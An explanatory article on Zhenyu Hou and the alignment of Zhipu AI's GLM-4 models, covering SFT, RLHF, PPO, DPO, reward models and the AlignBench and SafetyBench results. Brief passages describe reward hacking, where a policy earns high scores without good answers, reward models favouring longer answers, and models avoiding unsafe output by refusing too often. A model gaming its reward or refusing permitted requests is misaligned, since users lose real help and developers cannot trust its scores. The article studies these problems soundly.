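# Zhenyu Hou and the alignment of the GLM-4 models

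## Zhenyu Hou and the alignment stages of GLM-4

Zhenyu Hou is a doctoral student in computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He works on GLM, a family of large language models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which trades abroad as Z.ai. He and Yilin Niu of Zhipu AI share first authorship of *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the company tuned its chatbot ChatGLM to human preferences. The team that built GLM-4, the company's main model of 2024, cites that paper for its own alignment method. Alignment here means training a model to follow instructions and to answer as people would want, including safely.

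According to his homepage, Hou took his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and began his PhD there in September 2021. He belongs to the university's Knowledge Engineering Group, where Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang advise him. His earlier papers dealt with graphs, which are data made up of nodes and the links between them. He now works on language models, agents and reinforcement learning, and his current focus includes "alignment and safety tuning with practical deployment constraints". None of the seven publications he selects for the page is about safety alone. ChatGLM-RLHF comes closest, since safety is one of the two main criteria its human annotators use to compare answers.

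The laboratory and the company overlap. Tang is also Zhipu's founder, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), and gave a keynote at a summit that Tsinghua and Zhipu co-hosted in January 2026. Hou has no comparable public profile. Searches in English and Chinese found no interviews with him or talks by him, so his known statements are a few lines on his homepage and technical papers, mostly with many co-authors. They reveal little about his own views on AI risk.

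Other researchers share his name. A Zhenyu Hou at Meta AI worked with Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) on *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a subject close enough to invite confusion. That paper does not appear on the Tsinghua student's homepage. Nor is it among the 14 papers on his profile at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, where he is a member of the Z.ai organisation. (The profile is incomplete, as ChatGLM-RLHF is missing from it too.)

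### From ChatGLM-130B to GLM-4

Most public information about how GLM-4 was made comes from *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a June 2024 team report, here called the GLM-4 report. Its account begins with GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that the team released in August 2022 as a match for OpenAI's GPT-3. The team had started training GLM-130B to follow instructions when ChatGPT appeared, which prompted them to add supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A slide deck from Tsinghua University also places both steps between GLM-130B and the chat product.

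ChatGLM-130B went online on 14 March 2023. On the same day the team released ChatGLM-6B, a 6.2-billion-parameter version that anyone could download and run in compressed form on a consumer graphics card. Zeng and colleagues write that the alignment of ChatGLM-6B was mostly SFT, and that they were still examining how to apply RLHF effectively. Second and third generations followed in June and October 2023.

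GLM-4 became available to paying developers on 16 January 2024, in a version the team labels GLM-4 (0116). GLM-4 All Tools, a variant that can use a web browser or run Python code without being told to, went onto the company's chat site, chatglm.cn. GLM-4 (0520) followed in May, with changes to both pre-training and alignment that the report does not list, and the cheaper GLM-4-Air and the downloadable GLM-4-9B followed in June. The team post-trained GLM-4-9B with the same pipeline and data as GLM-4 (0520), so it is the closest outsiders can get to examining GLM-4's alignment directly. Zhipu has since released newer models, including GLM-5.4 in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

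### What each stage takes in and changes

Before alignment, GLM-4 was pre-trained on about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly Chinese and English. Pre-training teaches a network to predict the next token, and a network with no other training may continue a question with three more questions, because web pages often do. Post-training covers everything that comes after. Zeng and colleagues give SFT, RLHF and safety alignment as examples of GLM-4's post-training, so the list may not be complete.

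SFT trains the model on pairs of a prompt and a good response. The objective is still next-token prediction, as in pre-training, but the text to predict is now the good response. If π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x, training lowers −log π(y | x) summed over all the pairs, which makes each example response more probable. Given a question, the trained model tends to answer it, in the manner of the examples. Hou and colleagues regard the SFT model as only preliminarily aligned, since it responds to instructions but may not do so helpfully or safely. Part of the reason is that plain SFT includes no bad answers marked as something to avoid.

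The choice of examples therefore matters a lot, and the GLM-4 team report that authentic human prompts and interactions were vital to the quality of alignment, in contrast to template-based or model-generated material. (Template-based data come from putting existing datasets into fixed patterns, such as "Summarise the following article".) A plausible explanation is that real users ask vague, mixed and oddly worded things that templates leave out. But Zeng and colleagues give no experiment or figure for the finding, so it rests on the team's experience of training four generations of models. The team also don't reject machine-made data altogether. One technique they list for the ChatGLM family, Self-Contrast, has the model generate large numbers of bad responses to its own prompts to avoid paying for human comparisons.

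For ChatGLM-6B and ChatGLM-130B, the developers wrote most of the prompt-response pairs themselves. For later models, the team combined in-house annotation with proprietary data acquired from third parties, under what they call strict quality control. Annotators score model responses on several dimensions, including safety, factuality, relevance, helpfulness and human preferences. Human preference is presumably an overall judgement, since it could hardly be independent of the other four. The GLM-4 report does not explain how the team weighs a helpful but unsafe response against a safe but useless one, and it does not separate the scores used to select examples for SFT from those used in RLHF.

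RLHF trains a language model on people's judgements of answers instead of example answers to copy. The practical reason Hou and colleagues give for the switch is that, as language models improve, it gets harder and more expensive to find people who can write a better answer than the model's own, whereas people can still tell which of two answers they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would probably favour. The language model being trained, called the policy, starts out as the SFT model. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score only approximates what people want, a KL penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far by lowering the reward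 as its outputs move away from those of the SFT model.

Zeng and colleagues credit SFT with most of the work of aligning the base model. RLHF, they write, can help further with a number of faults:

- response rejection, where the model declines a request;
- unsafe answers;
- Chinese and English tokens mixed within one response;
- loss of coherence over several turns of conversation.

Language mixing is an expected fault in a bilingual model, and it shows how a complaint from users can become a training signal. In the annotation rules of Hou and colleagues, an unexpected mixture of Chinese and English counts against a response's helpfulness. Annotators who follow the rule tend to prefer the answer with less mixing, the reward model learns this preference from thousands of such choices, and the policy loses reward when it slips into the other language. Refusals and unsafe answers are harder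 to fix together, because reducing one can increase the other. A model can avoid nearly all unsafe answers by refusing often, and a reward model that favors cautious answers will push it that way. The GLM-4 report doesn't give the rates of refusals and unsafe answers before and after RLHF that would show whether it reduced both.

Safety alignment is the least distinct of the three stages. Its own data comes from harmful question-and-answer pairs that a red team (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) and others elicit from GLM-4. Annotators then improve these pairs for further training. The aim is narrower than in the other stages, since it is to replace the model's harmful answers with better ones. But safety is also a criterion in the preference comparisons, and the team screens alignment data for it as well. The report describes no separate training algorithm for this stage, so safety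 work is probably better understood as part of SFT and RLHF than as a third step that follows them.

### The evidence for Hou's part in GLM-4

The link between Hou and GLM-4's alignment rests mainly on a citation. Zeng and colleagues cite ChatGLM-RLHF when they write that SFT and RLHF achieved most of the alignment of GLM-4. They name the paper again in their list of ChatGLM techniques, as their practices of applying PPO and DPO, two algorithms for training on preferences. Just after that list, they write that GLM-4 and GLM-4 All Tools "were trained and aligned by using the techniques above". Taken literally, this means some form of Hou's pipeline was used to make GLM-4.

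The ChatGLM-RLHF paper offers circumstantial support. Hou and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that models refined through the pipeline were serving users on chatglm.cn and in the mobile apps, and GLM-4 All Tools had been running on that site since January. However, they trained and tested models of 6 and 32 billion parameters in their experiments, and included GLM-4 (0116) in their results only for comparison.

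Author lists do not help much in separating Hou's work from his colleagues'. The GLM-4 report lists its 57 authors alphabetically by first name, which puts Zhenyu Hou 56th, and does not state who did what. All eleven ChatGLM-RLHF authors are on the list, so any of the eleven could have carried the method over to GLM-4, as could an engineer named on neither paper. Hou's selected publications include ChatGLM-RLHF but not the GLM-4 report, which may be a clue to his role.

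Hou has a second, weaker connection to GLM-4's alignment through *ChatGLM-Math* (2024), which is also listed on his Hugging Face profile. The paper presents a way to improve a model's mathematics by having it criticise its own solutions, without manual annotation. The GLM-4 team write that they have been using such techniques to strengthen mathematical reasoning. Hou was only a co-author, though, and the paper is more about solving problems correctly than about human preferences.

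The GLM-4 report does not give enough detail to establish how far the published pipeline shaped GLM-4. It omits the number of human comparisons used, the size of the reward model, and any test of the model before and after RLHF. It also does not specify whether PPO or DPO trained the released versions. The May version had upgraded alignment, but the upgrade could have been anything from new data to a different algorithm. Hou jointly led the paper that documents the company's RLHF method, and the GLM-4 team identify this method as theirs, but it is much harder to trace any particular strength or weakness of GLM-4 to him.

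### AlignBench

There is no before-and-after test of GLM-4, so the best common measure is AlignBench, which both *ChatGLM-RLHF* and the GLM-4 team use. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2023) designed it to measure how well language models serve users in Chinese, at a time when the established Chinese tests consisted of exam questions. The benchmark has 683 open-ended queries in eight categories: professional knowledge (124), role play (116), mathematics (112), logical reasoning (92), writing (75), fundamental language tasks (68), advanced Chinese understanding (58) and open-ended questions (38). Some queries come from the use of an online chat service, and researchers wrote others to be difficult. To keep the test hard, the AlignBench team had three models, including ChatGLM, answer the candidate queries and discarded the half with the highest average scores.

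Each query has a reference answer that GPT-4 drafted and human annotators corrected, searching the web for evidence when the question required knowledge. To grade a model, GPT-4 reads the query, the model's response and the reference answer, comments on the response along dimensions suited to the type of task, and then gives a score from 1 to 10. The reference answer counts as an 8. With this anchor, GPT-4 gives fewer nines and tens, which brings its scoring closer to that of people.

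Liu and colleagues calculate the overall score as the mean of a reasoning score, which averages mathematics and logic, and a language score, which averages the other six categories. Mathematics and logic therefore make up half of the overall score but only 30% of the queries. A training method that improves writing and conversation but not mathematics will look weaker on the overall score than its users might find it.

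To test how reliably GPT-4 judges answers, Liu and colleagues had people rate 3,200 answers from eight models. When GPT-4 and the human raters each preferred one of two answers, they agreed about 75% of the time. Their average scores for each model had a correlation of 0.998, but the models ranged from GPT-4 down to a small Chinese adaptation of Llama 2, and models that far apart are fairly easy to rank. The correlation is weaker evidence that GPT-4 can reliably rank two strong models a tenth of a point apart. Liu and colleagues also warn that model judges can favour long answers and answers in their own style.

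AlignBench's authors also have some stake in how GLM models score, since they come largely from Tsinghua and Zhipu. Hou's two advisers, Tang and Dong, are the corresponding authors. The design does not obviously favour GLM models, since ChatGLM helped select the hard questions and the judge is a competitor's model. For anyone concerned with safety, a more serious limit is that the curators kept only queries they considered safe and not sensitive. AlignBench tests whether answers to ordinary requests are useful and correct, so a model could score highly and still handle dangerous requests very poorly.

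Comparing scores from the two GLM papers also requires care, because the GLM-4 team used a later version of the benchmark, AlignBench-v1.1, which has better references and on which almost all models score lower than before. Hou and colleagues report an overall score of 7.75 for GLM-4 (0116), while Zeng and colleagues report 7.66.

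## How ChatGLM-RLHF trains a model on human preferences

Hou and colleagues follow a basic RLHF recipe that was standard by 2024. Most of their additions concern problems they met when applying it to a production model, such as scores that favoured longer responses and a chatbot that stopped giving its own name.

### Prompts and comparisons

The team drew up a taxonomy of what users might want and made sure that each category had enough prompts. A classifier then graded each prompt on whether its intention and meaning were clear and whether a model could answer it. A request for a three-day Beijing itinerary on a budget of under 5,000 passes. "Christmas, Reindeer, Christmas Tree" fails because its meaning is unclear, and a question about tomorrow's winning lottery number fails because no model can answer it. Filtering spares annotators from comparing answers to nonsensical prompts, but it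 also means that the policy gets little training at this stage on the unclear or unanswerable messages that public chatbots receive, where the best response is often to ask a question or admit ignorance.

Each annotator sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better response overall, after considering helpfulness and safety. A helpful response meets every requirement of the prompt and is accurate, logically consistent and fluent. A safe one avoids harmful or toxic content and anything that could provoke controversy. The responses come from various chat models and sampling settings because the reward model must score answers of widely varying quality. The team discards ties and circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The final set has 221,866 comparisons. The conversations average 2.4 turns, and the responses are about 268 tokens long.

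ChatGLM-RLHF trains its reward model only on the annotator's overall choice between two answers. If one answer is more useful and the other is safer, the annotator decides which is better overall, but the training data doesn't include the reason.

### The reward model

The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, and r(x, y) is the score it gives to response y after prompt x. If r₁ is the score of the response the annotator chose and r₂ the score of the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is

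−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training lowers the loss over all the comparisons, so it pushes chosen responses above rejected ones.

The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so scores of 10 and 8 do as well as scores of 1 and −1. Hou and colleagues found that the scores swung widely during training and added a second term, r₁² + r₂², to keep them near zero. This term is 164 for the first pair and 2 for the second. They don't report how much weight they gave it.

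People also tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, and a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. To reduce this bias, the team sorts the comparisons into buckets by the difference in length between the two responses, then balances each bucket so that the longer response wins as often as the shorter one. In a made-up example, if the longer response won 700 comparisons in a bucket and lost 300, keeping 300 of each would make length useless for predicting the winner in that bucket. Narrower buckets remove more of the bias.

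Balancing has a drawback, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that in earlier research, balancing data by length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people prefer the longer response. The paper also warns that a reward model usually relies on several superficial features at once, so suppressing one can lead training to reinforce the others. Hou and colleagues don't compare reward models trained with and without balancing, so the net effect on ChatGLM is unknown.

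On a test set of carefully checked comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher score to the response people preferred 65% of the time, so the policy learns from a score that contradicts about one human judgement in three. The 6-billion-parameter model matched people's preferences 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. These results are less poor than they look because people also disagree with one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, reports that annotators agreed with one another about 73% to 77% of the time and that reward models predicted their choices 70% to 72% of the time, though the comparison is loose because the datasets differ. The larger ChatGLM reward model reached only 68% on its own training data, which may reflect noisy labels as well as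 a limited model.

### PPO and the KL penalty

Before training the policy, the team has the model write several responses to each prompt and scores them with the reward model. The team then removes prompts whose scores barely vary, because the policy can learn little from responses that are rated about equally.

PPO then works in cycles. Once the reward model has scored a batch of the policy's responses, the algorithm makes those that did better than expected more probable and the others less so. A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation. The difference between the outcome and the expectation is the advantage, A. In the form given in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), PPO takes the ratio ρ of each token's new probability to its old one and maximises

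min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)

where the clip function holds ρ within a narrow band around 1. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, a token that led to a good result earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. Each cycle uses fresh responses from the updated policy, which makes PPO an online algorithm.

The score that PPO works to increase includes the KL penalty:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

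Here π is the policy, π₀ is the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and a response has become 20 times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. Further from that text, the policy can produce responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. He, Qu and colleagues, in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, point out that clipping limits each step relative to the current policy, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the SFT model. Without the KL penalty, many small steps could add up to a large drift. Most RLHF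 methods still include a KL term, according to *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2025), although some newer algorithms that use rule-based rewards drop it.

To train a 32-billion-parameter model this way, Hou and colleagues needed at least 8 to 16 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 processors, for two to three days. Generating the responses took more than 80% of that time. The team therefore gave up pipeline parallelism, a standard way of spreading a model's layers over many processors, because it leaves processors idle while the model generates text.

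### Subtracting a reference score

Scores also vary greatly from one task to another, for reasons that include the style and length of typical answers. A high score may just mean that the prompt belongs to a high-scoring task. Hou and colleagues correct for this by generating one reference response to each prompt before training begins. During training, they subtract its score from the score of each new response:

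r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) − KL penalty

In an invented example, a writing response scores 3.0 and its reference 2.9, while a maths response scores −0.5 and its reference −1.5. The writing response has a much higher raw score, but subtracting the reference scores leaves it with 0.1 and the maths response with 1.0. These differences better reflect how much each response improves on what the model could already do.

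In theory, subtracting a fixed reference score doesn't change the policy that training should reach. The score is a constant for its prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding such a constant to the reward leaves the best possible policy unchanged. The policy only chooses among answers to the prompt it is given, so adding the same amount to all their scores doesn't affect which is best. But the subtraction can help during training. Until the critic has learned that writing tasks tend to get high scores, raw scores would lead PPO to reinforce a mediocre piece of writing and discourage a good maths solution. Ouyang and colleagues had shifted all their scores by a single amount so that human-written answers averaged zero, but a single shift can't correct for differences between prompts.

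Hou and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Tianhao Wu and others with a similar switch from absolute to relative feedback. In March 2024, a month before the ChatGLM paper, Shen and colleagues, in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, proposed sampling several baseline responses per prompt from the SFT model. Averaging their scores should give a steadier baseline than relying on one response, which may be unusually good or bad. Neither approach removes the incentive for reward hacking, since a trick that raises a response's score also raises its difference from the baseline. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) addresses this problem with a related method that passes the reward through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at high scores.

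The evidence for the reference score in ChatGLM is thin. Hou and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model with and without it, under the same settings, and plotted the reward and the KL divergence (the drift from the SFT model) during training. Reward rose similarly in both runs. The run with the reference score started near zero, but subtracting that score guarantees this, because at the start the policy and the reference come from almost the same model. They also report that the training loss was steadier with the reference score.

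ChatGLM-RLHF reports that KL divergence rose much less in the run without the reference score, "thereby drifting less far from the original SFT model, as expected". Taken literally, this counts against the method, since the run without the reference score gained about as much reward while drifting less. The passage is meant to support the reference score, so the paper may have swapped the two labels, but the sentence as printed isn't evidence for it. The paper also doesn't compare the two finished models on AlignBench or with human judges.

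### Forgetting after RLHF

RLHF also damaged some of the model's existing abilities. When asked who it was, the SFT model said it was ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant". It also began to make errors in JSON, a strict text format that lets other software read a model's output. The JSON errors are more serious because they can break products that rely on that output.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the prompts used in RLHF differ from those used in SFT, and that the reward model misses fine details. For example, one misplaced bracket makes a JSON file invalid without making the answer look much worse. Developers estimate the KL penalty by sampling from the policy, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes. If the training prompts rarely ask for JSON or for the model's name, the penalty therefore does little to constrain how the model handles those requests.

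The remedy is to keep doing a little SFT during RLHF. At each step, the team adds the usual next-token loss on a small set of human-written prompt-response pairs for particular tasks:

total loss = −(reward) − β × (sum of log π(y | x) over those pairs)

The first part pushes the policy towards higher scores, and the second keeps it likely to produce the written examples. Ouyang and colleagues had addressed a version of this problem in 2022, although Hou and colleagues write that earlier studies paid it little attention. RLHF had made InstructGPT worse at standard language tests, so Ouyang's team mixed pre-training text into PPO to compensate. The ChatGLM version is more targeted because the team can choose examples of the specific behaviour that got worse. The engineers' practical advice is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often the model failed before and after the change.

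### DPO with a reward model

DPO avoids most of the machinery of PPO. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal, a high reward with a KL penalty, and work out the ideal policy for it, which gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). Rearranging this formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

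When two responses answer the same prompt, the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's pairwise loss, with y₁ as the better response and y₂ as the worse, gives

−log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))

Developers can minimise the DPO loss directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, without using a critic or generating new responses during training. This let the ChatGLM team run DPO on the same efficient parallel set-up as SFT.

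The original form of DPO doesn't need a reward model, but Hou and colleagues train one to pick pairs of responses with clearly different scores. This lets them build training pairs without asking people to label each one, although any mistakes the reward model makes pass into the data. Later research gives some support to this choice. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) found that a separate preference model is a key reason why versions of DPO that repeatedly generate new pairs outperform the one-off version.

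It was unsettled whether PPO's extra computation produces a better model. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, using models much smaller than ChatGLM-32B. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a comparison on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's output 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. The study's explanation is that DPO learns from fixed pairs, which may no longer resemble what the model writes, while PPO always trains on the model's current output.

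### Results in 2024

Hou and colleagues tested both algorithms on an October 2023 version of ChatGLM-32B. GPT-4 graded the answers on AlignBench as follows.

| AlignBench category | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 6.62 | 6.41 | 6.97 |
| Fundamental language tasks | 6.53 | 6.87 | 7.06 |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 |
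| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Open-ended questions | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 |
| Role play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 |
| Logical reasoning | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 |
| Overall | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 |

DPO and PPO both clearly improved on SFT, and the 6-billion-parameter model showed the same order, with 4.58 for SFT, 4.80 for DPO and 4.90 for PPO. PPO's lead over DPO is much less certain, because it was 0.07 points on the larger model, and DPO was ahead in writing, open-ended questions, role play and maths. ChatGLM-RLHF reports no repeated runs that would show how much the scores vary by chance.

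Hou and colleagues conclude that the reward model suits creative tasks better than reasoning, since people respond more to style and format than to careful thought. The maths scores and the slight fall in professional knowledge fit this explanation, but the logic score doesn't, because PPO raised it by 0.60, more than it raised the writing score.

People then compared the PPO and SFT models on 400 Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight categories, with two annotators for every instruction. PPO won 30% of the comparisons, SFT won 15%, and 55% were ties. The paper's headline figure of "15% more wins" refers to the difference in percentage points; PPO won twice as often as SFT. The team had told annotators to call ties freely so that a win would mean a clear advantage. The difference between about 120 wins and 60 is too large to be explained by chance.

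The margin was 32 points in creative writing, 26 in role play and 22 in knowledge, but only 4 in logic and 2 in maths. Each category had 50 instructions, so one instruction is worth two points. Programming rose by 16 points, which surprised the researchers because their reward model has difficulty detecting errors in code. Most of the programming questions asked for practical guidance, such as how to install software on Linux, so the gain is weak evidence that the model writes better programs.

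### Longer answers

Longer responses could explain part of these gains, as Hou and colleagues concede for creative writing. ChatGLM-32B's average response grew from 306 tokens after SFT to 380 after PPO and 411 after DPO, even though they tried to remove length bias from the reward model. Model judges still tend to favour longer answers. In tests of judge models for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people considered two responses equally good and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. ChatGLM-RLHF's human evaluation is only a partial check, since people also tend to favour longer answers.

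The smaller model provides better evidence about whether PPO did more than lengthen responses, but ChatGLM-RLHF overlooks it. The paper says that all the trained models gave longer responses than the SFT model, yet its own figures show that the 6-billion-parameter model's average fell from 255 tokens to 237 after PPO. The model's overall AlignBench score still rose, and its writing score rose from 6.72 to 7.13. DPO lengthened the same model's responses by two thirds but produced a lower overall score than PPO. PPO must therefore have improved something other than length at that size. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect of length is still hard to separate from other improvements, and comparing answers of similar length would have helped.

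### Safety without a test

The introduction to the ChatGLM paper says the pipeline produces "more helpful, safe, and aligned responses", but no experiment measures safety. AlignBench leaves out sensitive queries, and none of the eight categories in the human evaluation covers harmful requests. The paper also gives only one overall figure for the reward model's accuracy, so accuracy on dangerous prompts could be much higher or lower.

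Ouyang and colleagues had handled this differently two years earlier. Their annotators put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In that evaluation, they also flagged outputs that were violent or sexual or that denigrated a protected group. The team ran separate tests for toxicity and bias. ChatGLM's annotators weighed safety in their choices, so RLHF may well have made the model safer. But training a model to be more helpful can also make it more willing to help with harmful requests, and the published scores would not show either change.

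## Safety tuning and Chinese-language alignment in GLM-4

The GLM-4 report covers safety in more detail than the ChatGLM-RLHF paper. In a short section, it describes how the team tried to make the model safe and gives scores on one safety test.

### Safety measures during training

As a first safety measure, Zeng and colleagues filtered the pre-training data, removing text that contained sensitive keywords, along with web pages on a predefined blacklist. They don't publish the keywords or the blacklist, or state how much text they removed. "Sensitive" could refer to pornography, violence, politics or all of these, and each would leave a different gap in the model's knowledge. Filtering by keyword can also remove a medical page about overdoses along with an advert for drugs, and it misses harmful text that uses euphemisms. A separate filter removed offensive language, but the team lists this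 with placeholder text and source code, as noise that lowers the quality of web data.

In the alignment phase, the team checked every training sample for safety and removed any that posed a potential risk. They don't specify what counted as a risk, or whether people or a classifier decided. A strict rule that removed every conversation in which a user asks for something dangerous would leave the model with few examples of a good response to such a request.

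The team also considered harmlessness when comparing several outputs for preference training. GLM-4's annotation rules are unpublished, so it is unclear whether annotators made a single overall choice, as in ChatGLM-RLHF.

The red team supplied the kinds of dangerous requests that filtering may have removed, and annotators corrected GLM-4's harmful answers to them. In an invented example, a tester asks for a scene in a novel where a character breaks into a neighbour's email, and the model includes working instructions. An annotator could keep the scene and cut the instructions. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether they used the corrected answers as SFT examples or paired them with the originals as the preferred responses for preference training.

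This method corrects only the faults that the red team finds, and a model trained to resist one attack may still fail against a reworded version. The GLM-4 report doesn't give the attack success rate before and after each round of training. It also doesn't specify the red team's size, the topics it tested or whether it included anyone from outside the company.

### What "Chinese alignment" measures

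The GLM-4 team make stronger claims about alignment in Chinese, which they measure with AlignBench. In AlignBench, "Chinese alignment" means the quality of a model's answers to requests in Chinese, including maths problems and writing tasks, rather than agreement with Chinese values or some other set of human values.

According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 judges every answer on factual correctness and how well it meets the user's needs, along with criteria suited to the task, such as creativity for writing or logical coherence for maths. Only the 38 open-ended questions, which contribute one twelfth of the overall score, have a "fairness and responsibility" criterion. The category closest to culture, advanced Chinese understanding, covers topics such as characters, idioms, sarcasm and history. A model can do well in it by interpreting idioms correctly, regardless of how it answers political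 or moral questions.

Other researchers use "alignment" just as loosely. *COIG-P* (2025) presents a Chinese preference dataset "for Alignment with Human Values" and also uses AlignBench as its primary benchmark.

Zeng and colleagues report the following scores on AlignBench-v1.1.

| Category | GLM-4 (0116) | GLM-4 (0520) | GPT-4 Turbo (2024-04-09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.20 | 7.89 | 8.32 |
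| Logical reasoning | 7.20 | 7.95 | 7.67 |
| Fundamental language tasks | 7.60 | 8.00 | 7.60 |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 8.19 | 7.86 | 7.57 |
| Open-ended questions | 8.45 | 8.11 | 8.37 |
| Writing | 7.88 | 8.04 | 7.75 |
| Role play | 8.05 | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| Professional knowledge | 8.56 | 8.47 | 8.59 |
| Overall | 7.66 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

In these results, the May version of GLM-4 ties with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, although the accompanying text claims that GLM-4 outperforms GPT-4 Turbo. Each model leads in four categories. The overall scores calculated from the category scores are 8.005 for GLM-4 and 8.003 for GPT-4 Turbo, a gap smaller than the rounding error. GLM-4 does beat an older version of GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 7.90. The introduction to the GLM-4 report more accurately describes GLM-4 as matching GPT-4 Turbo.

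Between January and May, GLM-4's average for maths and logic rose from 7.20 to 7.92, while its average for the six language categories slipped from 8.12 to 8.09. The whole improvement in "Chinese alignment" therefore came from better reasoning. The May model scored lower on advanced Chinese understanding and open-ended questions, though a drop of about 0.3 on so few questions could be partly chance. It still trailed GPT-4 Turbo most in maths.

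The improved reference answers in AlignBench-v1.1 matter because the judge relies heavily on them. Liu and colleagues describe a question whose correct answer was India but whose reference answer was Japan. GPT-4 graded by the faulty reference, even though it answered correctly when asked directly.

A second test of Chinese ability uses a program rather than a model to check the answers. The GLM-4 team translated IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as ending an email with a particular postscript, and dropped instructions that make no sense in Chinese, such as those about capital letters. Under strict marking, GLM-4 (0520) followed 78.0% of the Chinese instructions, against 79.1% for GPT-4 Turbo (2024-04-09) and 80.4% for Claude 3 Opus. This supports the claim that GLM-4 was close to the leading models of early 2024 in Chinese, but not that it was ahead.

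### SafetyBench

The GLM-4 team tested safety with *SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023), which Jie Tang and several other team members had worked on. It contains 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, each with one correct answer. The researchers adapted some from existing datasets and took about 2,000 from exams, including middle-school papers on health, morality and law. ChatGPT generated about 3,500 more, which the researchers checked by hand.

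GLM-4 was tested on a filtered Chinese version with 2,100 questions, 300 in each of seven categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The figures for guessing and for ChatGLM2, the company's 2023 model, come from Zhang and colleagues. The rest come from Zeng and colleagues.

| Category | Guessing | ChatGLM2 | GLM-4 (0520) | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo (2024-04-09) | GPT-4 (0613) |
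|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and morality | 36.0 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 92.7 |
| Illegal activities | 26.0 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| Mental health | 28.3 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Offensiveness | 48.9 | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 87.7 |
| Physical health | 35.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.7 | 92.0 | 96.7 |
| Privacy and property | 27.8 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
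| Unfairness and bias | 49.8 | 66.3 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| Overall | 36.0 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 89.7 |

GLM-4 and Claude 3 Opus differ overall by about seven questions out of 2,100, so the team's description of the two as comparable is fair. The gap between GLM-4 and GPT-4 (0613) is about 53 questions.

Zeng and colleagues write that GLM-4 trails the GPT-4 family especially on physical health, which they attribute to the questions requiring common sense about the physical world. But GLM-4 scores slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo in that category, and only the older GPT-4 (0613) is clearly better. On unfairness and bias, GLM-4 is 7.3 points behind GPT-4 (0613) and 9 behind GPT-4 Turbo, and its score of 66.0 is not far above the 50 or so that guessing would produce. The number of mistakes gives the team's emphasis some justification, because GLM-4 got 23 physical-health questions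 wrong, more than double GPT-4 (0613)'s 10. On unfairness and bias, the counts were 102 and 80. Still, the report doesn't discuss the bias result, which deserved a mention.

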